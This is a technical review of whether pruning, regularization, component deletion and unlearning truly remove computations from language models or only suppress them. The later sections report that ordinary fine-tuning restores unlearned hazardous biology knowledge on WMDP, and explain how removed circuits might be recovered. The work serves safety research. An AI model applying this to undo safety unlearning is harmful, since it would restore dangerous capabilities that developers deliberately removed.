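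Even a computation that training no longer reinforces may survive after its weights shrink considerably. Normalization layers can cancel a uniform reduction in the weights that feed them. If a circuit's weights have shrunk to a third of their original size but kept their structure, further training may only need to scale them up again.

### Why early and late decay differ

Weight decay also influences which solution training finds, and its influence seems to depend on when weight decay starts. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and switched weight decay on or off during training.

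With weight decay throughout training, the network misclassified about 5% of new pictures. Switching the decay off after 100 epochs made no measurable difference. Switching it on only after 50 epochs raised the error to about 7%, and starting later was no better than using no decay. Golatkar and colleagues also applied decay for only 50 epochs. Compared with no decay, accuracy was 1.92 percentage points higher when those epochs began at the start of training, 1.39 points higher when they began at epoch 25, and 0.24 points higher when they began at epoch 50.

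The late penalty visibly changed the overall size of the weights, so the network was not stuck. A network with weight decay from epoch 50 to 100 ended with smaller weights than one with weight decay from epoch 0 to 50, yet it classified new pictures less well. The early penalty evidently did not help by making the final weights small.

However, the late penalty was also weaker. Golatkar and colleagues lowered the learning rate by 3% every epoch, which also reduced the weight decay applied at each step. By the formula above, a 50-epoch delay removes about 78% of the total decay. This reduction probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gain fell almost sixfold between the windows that opened at epochs 25 and 50, while the amount of decay only about halved. A constant learning rate should separate timing from amount more cleanly, but the networks trained that way made almost twice as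 many errors, and the result was inconclusive.

The idea of a critical period comes from earlier work by Achille and colleagues, who changed the data instead of the penalty. They trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then gave it 160 epochs of sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error stayed above normal and could be three times as high. A 40-epoch stretch of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and later stretches had little or no effect. Training on upside-down pictures first did no lasting damage. Pure noise was less harmful than blur, apparently because training on blurred pictures fits the network to images without fine detail.

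Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how much the network depended on each layer. Training on blurred pictures concentrated the Fisher information in the top layer. It moved back to the middle layers if training switched to sharp pictures early, but its distribution hardly changed if the switch came after a long period of blur. This fits the view that later training mostly builds on existing structure.

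Both studies used small image classifiers and measured accuracy on new pictures, which is weak evidence about any particular computation. A late penalty could delete a circuit without affecting that accuracy if something else did the same job. The experiments suggest that late weight decay is a poor substitute for early weight decay, but they don't show whether it leaves a given circuit in a language model intact. Determining that requires measuring the circuit before and after adding the weight decay.

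### Tests on language models

Bordt and colleagues came close to testing late weight decay on a language model. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, then mixed benchmark questions into the next 2.5 billion, repeating some of them 144 times. After another 12.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model did no better on those questions than on questions it had never seen. When the clean text was 100 million tokens repeated many times, the model kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen, so new text seems to be important for forgetting.

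They then continued training the model from the point just after the contamination, using four different decay coefficients. Stronger decay made it forget faster. The difference was so large that they plotted the strongest setting over 120 steps and the usual 0.1 over 62,500. In every case, the model's advantage on the repeated questions shrank faster than decay alone would explain, and the model forgot them even without any decay. Training on new text therefore caused much of the forgetting.

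This is good evidence that a penalty made stronger partway through training can speed up the loss of isolated, memorized examples. It is weaker evidence of removal, because the study did not test relearning, and the difference it measured between seen and unseen questions would also disappear if very strong decay ruined the model. Benchmark questions are also easy to forget, because almost nothing in ordinary text reinforces them. Four repetitions of each question raised OLMo-7B's accuracy by 17 points, but 25,000 steps of further pretraining removed 87% of that gain.

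Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, compared weight decay in pretraining with weight decay in fine-tuning. They pretrained a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters several times, with decay coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0, and fine-tuned each version on two sets of reasoning problems. They combined three learning rates, three batch sizes and fine-tuning decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0, for a total of 216 fine-tuned models. Higher decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning, whatever decay they used in fine-tuning.

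Weight decay would again shrink weights far more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Pretraining took about 14,000 steps at a high learning rate, so a decay of 1.0 would leave an unsupported weight at about 4% of its size, compared with 73% at the usual 0.1. In fine-tuning on the larger set of problems, even a decay of 1.0 would leave about 91% at the lowest learning rate and a batch size of 64. The experiment measured how well each model learned something new and didn't track what happened to an old computation. Han and colleagues did find that the matrices that determine where attention heads attend were close to full rank at the default pretraining decay of 0.1. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved their effective rank, so they used about half as many independent directions.

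A penalty can also target a computation by name. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied attention heads in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads learn to connect words that are related grammatically, such as a verb and its object. They normally appear quite suddenly, 20,000 to 30,000 steps into pretraining. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on exactly this attention:

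Ω(w) = Σ (attention between grammatically related words)

With the penalty in place throughout training, the heads did not form. After 100,000 steps, the penalized model chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the normal model. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the heads formed as usual and the model predicted missing words slightly better than normal. When they lifted it much later, grammatical attention never rose suddenly as it does in the normal model. By then the model had developed another way to predict words, which began to emerge at about step 6,000.

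These results are a clear case of prevention. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a similar penalty, also during pretraining, to stop induction heads from forming. The most direct test of late constraints would be to add the penalty to a finished model, remove it, and compare how quickly the heads return with how quickly they form in a model that had the penalty from the start. The BERT result also suggests that a model penalized for one attention pattern may still do the same job in another way, so researchers should measure the ability as well as the pattern.

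### Making attention sparse after pretraining

Late regularizers can still reorganize a pretrained model thoroughly. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took two pretrained models and removed almost all the connections through which attention moves information between tokens. They wanted to make the models' circuits easier to read, and they required the models to predict text about as well as before.

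In an ordinary attention head, each token i has a query vector q_i and each token j has a key vector k_j. The product q_i·k_j determines how much i attends to j. A function called softmax turns these products into positive shares that add up to 1, so no share is ever exactly zero and a little information always gets through. Draye and colleagues added a gate to every connection:

gate A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i·k_j), otherwise 0

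output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and d is the length of a key. Q, K and V contain the queries, the keys and the information to be moved. When a gate is 0, nothing passes through it. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so the researchers could load the pretrained weights unchanged.

Suppose a token can attend to two others, with query-key products of 2 and −4 and 64-dimensional keys. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 0.68 and 0.32. With gates, the first connection is open with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.02. The second token used to supply about a third of the information and now usually supplies none. The expected number of open connections is 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90, which training can lower by gradient descent because it depends smoothly on the queries and keys.

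A fixed penalty on open connections might be too weak to matter or strong enough to ruin the model. Draye and colleagues therefore minimized the number of connections subject to a limit τ on the prediction loss. They used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into an adjustable term:

max over μ > 0, min over w: [expected open connections + μ(prediction loss − τ)]

Training alternates between updating the weights w and the multiplier μ. When the loss is above τ, μ rises, and restoring the model's predictions becomes more important. When the loss is below τ, μ falls, so the pressure toward sparsity grows and training cuts more connections. Draye and colleagues also added a KL penalty toward the original model, so their method keeps the outputs close to the original model's while greatly changing the internal connections.

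| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. A loss increase of 0.02 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 means it fell by about 4%. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. In GPT-2, the average attention head now has far fewer open connections than there are tokens in the text, so it moves no information at most positions.

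This late penalty achieved so much partly because the models trained for a long time. GPT-2 trained for 1.2 million steps and OLMo-7B for 400,000, although at a typical fine-tuning learning rate, which fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The penalty also acted directly on the connections, while weight decay shrinks all weights regardless of what they do.

### Was the old circuit concentrated or replaced?

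Draye and colleagues tested copying by having each model repeat a string of letters. They ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the correct answer, then counted how many they had to keep to explain 90% of the model's preference for that answer. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads. The sparse version needed 9, and those showed the typical pattern of induction heads more cleanly. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and up to 97 times fewer connections.

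The model can still copy, but it now uses a smaller circuit. The nine heads may have been the core of the old circuit, with training removing the rest, or different heads may have taken over. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on two other tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and choosing a later year. The lists of heads overlapped by 40% to 50%. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that sparse training kept part of the old structure and reorganized the rest.

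That seems a fair reading, though the overlap in heads is hard to interpret because no chance level is given. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of 60 would share about 42% of their members, while two random lists of 10 would share about 7%. An overlap of 40% to 50% would therefore be strong evidence of continuity if the lists had about 10 heads, but almost no evidence if they had about 60.

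The comparison also lacks a control for the additional training. *Navigating by Old Maps* found that the components a task depends on can change even in ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.2 million steps is a long time for that to happen. A copy of GPT-2 trained for as long on the same text, without the sparsity penalty, would show how much of the change the penalty caused. Measuring each head's induction score at regular intervals would help distinguish the two explanations. If the circuit became concentrated, heads with high scores at the start should keep them while weaker ones fade. If it was replaced, heads with low scores should rise as the old ones fall.

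Researchers could also test whether the unused heads have lost their function by forcing all the gates open. If the old heads start copying again, their computation was only suppressed. This is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between the products q_i·k_j for a given token, while the gates depend on their actual values. Subtracting 10 from both products in the example above gives −8 and −14. The softmax shares are still 0.68 and 0.32, but the first gate is now open only about 3 times in 10,000, and the second almost never. Training could therefore shut down a head and leave its old attention pattern intact. In GPT-2, it could do much of this by changing a constant that the model adds to every key.

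If that fails, a relearning test would still be worthwhile. The researcher would drop the sparsity penalty, train the model on ordinary text with the gates open, and check whether the original 61 heads return. The proper control is a model that had sparse attention from the start of pretraining and so never had the larger circuit. If the heads return no faster than a similar circuit forms in the control, then sparse training removed them.

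Draye and colleagues trained OLMo-7B with LoRA, which kept the pretrained matrices frozen. Anyone who has the LoRA correction as a separate file can therefore recover the original model exactly, with all its old circuits, by subtracting the correction and opening the gates. If the developers publish only the sum of the pretrained matrices and the correction, an outsider can't do this and would have to train the model further to find out how much of the old computation can be recovered.

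## Deleting parts of the network and retraining

Unlike masks and regularizers, which leave every part of the network in place, ablation takes a part out. Once a developer has cut a neuron or a normalization layer out of the architecture, no later training can bring it back. But the network may still perform the deleted part's function, because other parts may already do the same job or may learn it during repair training.

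Retraining can bring back a deleted part if the developer only set its weights to zero and left it in the network. Suppose a neuron computes v × GELU(u × x), where GELU is the activation function in GPT-2. When its input is 0, GELU has a value of 0 and a slope of 0.5. Setting u to zero therefore makes the neuron's output zero. But the gradient for u is proportional to v, which hasn't been zeroed, so the next training step can make the output nonzero again. If u and v are both zero, both gradients are zero and the output stays at zero, provided that any bias the neuron has is zero too. Using a mask to hold the zeroed weights fixed also keeps training from restoring them.

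### Repair without any training

Researchers usually study what part of a network does by replacing its output, a method called activation patching, without changing its weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The replacement was the same layer's output on other prompts, so it had a normal size but carried the wrong information.

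They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, where a logit is the score that the model turns into a probability. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is wrong. Since later layers may also depend on the missing information, we would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later layers changed their own contributions:

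compensation = Σ (direct effect after deletion − direct effect before), summed over later layers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 4.0 to the logit of "baseball". When researchers delete that layer, a later attention layer adds 1.5 more than before, and some late MLPs that normally reduce the logit do so by 1.3 less. The logit therefore falls by 1.2 instead of 4.0, which means the rest of the network has offset 70% of the deletion's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found about this much compensation in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The weights had not changed, so whatever compensated was already in the network.

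Not all of this compensation comes from a backup copy of the computation. In one example, deleting attention layer 18 raised the contribution of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged, which looks like a backup. The late MLPs, however, seem to lower the score of whatever answer the model favors. They lower it less when the answer has less support, and they can do so without storing the fact themselves. They account for more of the compensation nearer the end of the network, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the backup attention layer replaces the information that later layers would have used or only raises the answer's final score.

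Earlier researchers had blamed dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect.

Self-repair also occurs when a single attention head is deleted. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found that it was common in the later layers but imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them, so only the final normalization can explain those cases. Normalization divides each vector by its own spread, so if deleting a head makes the vector shorter, normalization scales up what remains.

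Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this rescaling matters. They calculated the direct effect of each head in GPT-2 Small twice, once with the normalization responding to the deletion and once with its scale held fixed. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model without normalization, they were identical.

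Self-repair makes tests of a late constraint harder to interpret, because a deleted part may have been important even if performance drops only slightly, and an ability that survives the deletion may never have needed relearning. Deleting every part that does the same job is more informative. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested models on copying strings of distinct tokens forwards or backwards. Forward copying relies on induction heads, which retrieve the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Backward copying relies on what they call anti-induction heads, which retrieve the token before it. Removing all the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, and removing all the anti-induction heads did the reverse. In models fine-tuned for one of the tasks, accuracy fell to zero without the relevant heads, so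 no other part of the network could immediately replace them.

### Pruning half the neurons and training again

What happens if the damaged model then trains further? Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early test with three small models, including DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, which are compressed versions of BERT and GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the models for three epochs to find and label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. Then they ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names:

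score = |average activation on place names − average activation on other words|

They set the weights of the top-scoring half to zero and retrained the model on the labeling task. These are the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, for names of every kind:

| | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, neurons tied to places | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
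| DistilGPT2, neurons tied to places | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning removed nearly all of DistilBERT's performance, but retraining restored nearly all of it, leaving a kept share of 0.01 after eight epochs. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then recovered to 0.955. The pruning also wiped out the recognition of people and organizations, which is hardly surprising because it removed half the neurons.

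Lo and colleagues also tracked where the concept reappeared. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names were in DistilBERT's last layer and 14% in layer 4. After retraining, 9% were in the last layer and 20% in layer 4. They conclude that the concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons that had responded to related words. After two epochs, one neuron that had responded most to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro" responded to "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another in layer 5 came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" while still responding to "Egyptian".

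The individual neurons are better evidence of this than the percentages. The score only ranks neurons, so some would land in the top half even if the model had learned nothing about places. By the figures above, pruning also removed about three-quarters of the neurons in the last layer but just under half of those in layer 4, which left fewer in the last layer to take up the concept. Lo and colleagues say they adjusted for the number of surviving neurons, but this adjustment may not remove the effect completely. In GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers.

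The more serious problem is the retraining data. The training set for the labeling task contains about 15,000 English sentences with 7,140 labeled places, and the models originally learned the task from it in three epochs, so relearning it in two is not obviously fast. The remaining half of the network could have learned the task afresh, helped by whatever it retained from pretraining. A simple control would be to prune the same neurons from DistilBERT before it had trained on the task, then fine-tune it for two epochs. If that model also reached about 0.915, surviving knowledge of the task would not be needed to explain the recovery. Testing whether the concept of a place had survived from pretraining would require a model that was never taught that concept.

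The DistilGPT2 results raise doubts about the pruning. Removing the neurons most tied to places lowered the model's score by 0.049, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.224. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that the quick adaptation is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT2 could do without the neurons ranked as most tied to places, so it had less to recover from. The model also finished at 0.507, well above its original 0.434, so at least some of the improvement was new learning rather than recovery.

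The experiment shows that pruning half of a small network is not a lasting barrier to someone who has data for the task. But it doesn't show whether a concept survived the pruning or the model learned it again. The test of expert excision on Qwen3.5 came closer to showing this, because its retraining data left out the life sciences.

### Taking out LayerNorm one piece at a time

Some deletions aim at a part that serves the whole network rather than at a concept. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before every attention layer, before every MLP and before the final readout:

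LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the vector for one token, μ is the average of its entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. Dividing by σ makes every component depend on every other, because anything that lengthens the vector shrinks the effect of everything else in it. Researchers who study circuits would like to remove this dependence, and they can do so by replacing σ with a constant, its average over many tokens. This makes the whole operation linear, so they can merge it into the neighboring weights.

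Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found that making this replacement everywhere at once broke GPT-2 Small. Its loss, normally about 3, stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number), and further training didn't help. When he froze one LayerNorm at a time and trained briefly in between, the loss sometimes spiked to about 20 but came back down. In a version where he froze many at once, the loss never came back down to the level of the other versions.

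Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. In the smallest model, they began with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, removing one every two training steps. They continued with those that feed the queries and keys of the attention layers, then those that feed the values, and removed the final one at step 104 of 300. An extra penalty kept the standard deviation similar across tokens, so that a constant would be a good substitute for it. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same data for as long with LayerNorm in place. They measured the loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text:

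| | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm are worse than the originals by 0.03 to 0.10. Part of that gap comes from the fine-tuning, which used a different collection of text and made the models with LayerNorm slightly worse on the Pile too. The deletion itself made the models slightly worse, by 0.065, 0.063, 0.009 and 0.017 compared with the fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters.

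Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same. They infer that LayerNorm gives a small benefit that the other parts of the network can't provide. Later results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the model and the method. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) faded out all of GPT-2's LayerNorms at the same time, using a gate that closed gradually. Some of the resulting models matched those of Baroni and colleagues, while others were modestly worse. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how abruptly the LayerNorms are removed than on how many are removed at once.

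In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers took a model of GPT-2's size with a different attention function and removed its 25 normalization layers over 3,400 steps. The model's performance fell by only 0.0087, and it improved on another collection of text. But these results compare the final model with its starting point, before it trained on another 1.3 billion tokens. Without a copy that received the same extra training, we can't tell how much that training made up for the removal of the layers.

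Average loss can also hide a failure on rare inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their median losses were similar (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 texts caused the difference in averages. They contained tabs, page breaks and other characters that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on a single token after one of these could reach millions. In the original model, dividing by σ presumably limited the oversized vectors that these characters produced. The fine-tuning had therefore not replaced a function of LayerNorm that is rarely needed for ordinary text.

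### Did the confidence neurons lose their function?

The final LayerNorm also lets a few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP affect the output probabilities. These neurons have large weights, but they change the logits of all tokens almost equally, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When one of them is active, though, it also lengthens the vector that LayerNorm receives. This raises σ, and dividing by the larger σ shrinks all the logits.

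Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2, and a neuron of this kind doubles σ. The logits become 2 and 1, and the probability of the first token falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order, but it is less confident. Researchers call these confidence neurons.

Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values, so that the neurons no longer responded to the text. This made the original model's predictions more confident. Their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm and absent in the model without LayerNorm, even though that model still had the same three neurons, with the same large weights, writing in directions that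 have almost no direct effect on the readout.

The confidence mechanism needed both the neurons and the division by σ, so it cannot run now that the division is gone. But the neurons' part of it is still in the weights. The readout ignores their output, so the prediction loss produces almost no gradient to change them, and weight decay would have shrunk them by only about 0.2% over the 500 steps. Restoring the final LayerNorm, which takes a few lines of code, might therefore bring back a working mechanism, though probably a badly adjusted one, since the rest of the network has adapted. This would be simple to test. A developer who wanted to remove the mechanism permanently should delete the neurons as well.

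In the smaller models, no other part of the network seems to have taken over regulating confidence. GPT-2 Medium became more confident without LayerNorm. Its entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned copy lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, so the loss of these neurons is enough to account for the extra confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the differences were much smaller, and the model without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the fine-tuned copy.

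The neurons don't explain why the models without LayerNorm predict worse. With the three neurons switched off, the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small still had a loss about 0.06 lower than the model without LayerNorm, which is nearly the whole original gap. Baroni and colleagues suspect that attention layers and MLPs work less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

The model could no longer perform a computation that depended on LayerNorm, and had not replaced it by the end of fine-tuning. The computation was probably not removed in the strict sense, since the surviving neurons should help the model relearn it faster if someone restored LayerNorm.

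Another feature that developed during training with LayerNorm mostly remained after LayerNorm was removed. In the original GPT-2 models, the vector for the first token in a text becomes several times longer than the rest, and many attention heads direct much of their attention to that token. The long vector had seemed to cause this attention pattern. Without LayerNorm, the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium stayed about as long as the others, but the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

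### Dropping the position signal

Most current models tell their attention heads where each token is by rotating the queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. This is called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The score between the tokens at positions i and j is

with RoPE: s(i, j) = q_i · R(j−i) k_j / √d

without it: s(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

where R(j−i) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Without the rotation, the model has no explicit information about order. It does have one indirect source, because a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

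RoPE also limits how much text a model can handle, because distances longer than any in training produce unfamiliar rotations. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model of half a billion parameters with RoPE for 14,000 steps, deleted the rotation from every layer at once, and trained for another 2,000 steps. The loss jumped, then returned to the level of a model that had kept RoPE for all 16,000 steps. It ended lower than the loss of a model trained without RoPE for all 16,000 steps.

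This comparison works much like a relearning test with a never-taught control. Both models ended with the same architecture, but the one first trained with RoPE did better after 2,000 steps without it than the control did after 16,000. It must have retained something it learned with RoPE. Gelberg and colleagues offer an explanation for the control's slow learning. At the start of training, the token vectors are nearly alike, so without position information every head spreads its attention almost evenly, and the gradients that would teach it to prefer a particular position are very small. RoPE provides such preferences from the start, which helps position-based heads form, including the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on. Dropping RoPE earlier in training gave worse results.

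The method also works on finished models. A 360-million-parameter model pretrained on 600 billion tokens regained over 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports a similar change to a 120-billion-parameter model late in training. The model's loss rose by about 0.12 and recovered quickly.

Deleting a component can also uncover an ability. On texts twice as long as those in training, the half-billion-parameter model with unmodified RoPE never found a specified item hidden in the text. The model that had dropped RoPE found the item in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the task, without any training on longer texts. Developers who delete a component should therefore check for new abilities as well as lost ones.

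Gelberg and colleagues prove that if every token in the input is the same, a model without position embeddings gives the same output at every position, whatever its weights, so no amount of training can teach it to count how many times a character repeats in such an input. But this limit no longer holds if even one token differs. If the text begins with a special start token, for example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives that token a weight of 1/i at position i, and later layers can work out the position from that weight. Deleting the embeddings therefore makes an exact function impossible on a narrow set of inputs but leaves a way to recover position on nearly all others. The heads that attend to the previous token probably learned to use such a way during the extra training. Measuring them at intervals would show whether the old heads adapted or new ones replaced them.

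### Limits that come with the architecture

Some limits come from the architecture, and they can show what later training is able to change. Veitsman and colleagues studied copying and retrieval tasks for which a mathematical theory predicts whether a transformer can learn a solution that also works on inputs longer than those in training. The theory predicts that a transformer can learn to copy strings in which every token is different, but not long strings with repeats, because "copy whatever followed it last time" no longer gives a unique answer when a token has occurred several times. Its predictions are the same for copying forwards and backwards.

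However, every pretrained model that Veitsman and colleagues tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, was better at copying forwards than backwards. They attribute this to pretraining, which builds stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads, presumably because ordinary text continues a pattern far more often than it reverses one.

They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between the two directions largely disappeared. Training on backward copying had strengthened the anti-induction heads, so a weakness left by pretraining was easy to correct. The limits predicted by the theory remained, and the model was perfect on the longer strings for all the tasks that the theory allows and none of the others. Its training loss had reached zero on those other tasks too.

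This is only one model, and the theory's formal results don't cover RoPE, though experiments with RoPE agree with it. Larger pretrained models show signs of the same limit. When they copied meaningless Latin passages of about 500 tokens, their mistakes almost always began at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the passage.

A restriction built into the architecture can thus survive fine-tuning that easily changes what the model learned in pretraining. But it is of little use for removing a chosen ability, because the developer can't choose what it prevents. The limit on copying applies to repeated tokens in long strings, whatever their subject, and the pretrained models copied repeats almost perfectly in strings of up to 50 tokens.

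## Unlearning losses and what later training brings back

Developers can rarely find a component that holds only the knowledge they want to remove, so most unlearning methods keep the architecture and train the weights on two sets of text. The forget set F represents what the model should lose, and the retain set R represents what it should keep. The methods differ mainly in the loss they apply to F.

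### Lowering the probability of an answer

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Pretraining made the text in F more probable by lowering the prediction loss, so the developer now trains the model to raise that loss. This is the same as minimizing

L_GA(w) = average over F of log p_w(y|x)

where p_w(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights w gives to answer y after prompt x. Every trainable weight can change. But gradient ascent doesn't retrace the steps of pretraining, because it computes its gradients from the finished model. It changes whichever weights now have the most effect on the probability of y, and some of these may only turn a stored fact into words.

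The loss also has no minimum, since log p can keep falling without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a simple classifier, the gradient stays at almost full strength even after the answer has become very improbable. The paper also tests gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters was trained to forget 1% of the authors. After only six steps, its answers were as close as they ever got to those of a model that had never seen these authors, and they then quickly got worse. With longer training, a model trained by gradient ascent tends to produce gibberish.

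Gradient difference adds ordinary training on R:

L_GD(w) = L_GA(w) + λ × average over R of [−log p_w(y|x)]

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Again, every trainable weight can change. The second term limits the damage to other knowledge, but it also protects any weights that the unwanted facts share with the wanted ones. This favors solutions that leave much of the network as it was.

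Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, weakens the push as an answer becomes less probable:

L_NPO(w) = (2/β) × average over F of log[1 + (p_w(y|x)/p_ref(y|x))^β]

Here p_ref is the probability before unlearning and β is a constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has the weight

W = 2p_w^β / (p_w^β + p_ref^β)

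At the start p_w equals p_ref, so W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less probable. This drop prevents the collapse, and with a retain term NPO was the only method in the study that forgot 10% of the authors and stayed useful. But Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing outputs with those of a model trained without these authors, a comparison that can't distinguish removal from suppression. The formula gives a reason to expect suppression, because although all the trainable weights can change here too, the loss barely changes any of them once the answer is improbable, even if the fact is still stored.

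### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at one chosen layer:

L_RMU(w) = average over F of ‖h_w(t) − cu‖² + α × average over R of ‖h_w(t) − h_0(t)‖²

In this formula, h_w(t) is the activation vector for token t, h_0(t) is the same vector in the original model, u is a fixed random vector of length 1, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for every token of the forget set toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant in which that point's distance from the origin is proportional to the length of the original activation vector.

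The method comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote the WMDP questions. In their first version, the direction was the difference between the activations for a prompt that described the model as a novice in a hazardous subject and those for a prompt that described it as an expert, rather than a random direction. They found it sufficient to train the chosen layer and the two before it. The other layers don't change, so any knowledge in them survives. The layers after the chosen one receive meaningless input when the text is hazardous. The three trained layers might only need to recognize such text and overwrite its activations.

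The first results suggested that unlearning had removed the knowledge. The accuracy of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes did little better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial prompts got hazardous answers from a larger model in fewer than 50 steps, but failed after 2,500 steps once that model had been through unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues concluded that their method did more than hide the knowledge superficially, but they had not tried training the models further.

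### What ordinary web text restores

Doshi and Stickland did try it, later in 2024. They took the RMU version of Zephyr that Li, Pan and colleagues had published, and treated other models with RMU or with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty on other text. They then fine-tuned all of these models for 1,000 steps on a general collection of web pages:

| WMDP biology accuracy | Original | Unlearned | After web text |
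|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
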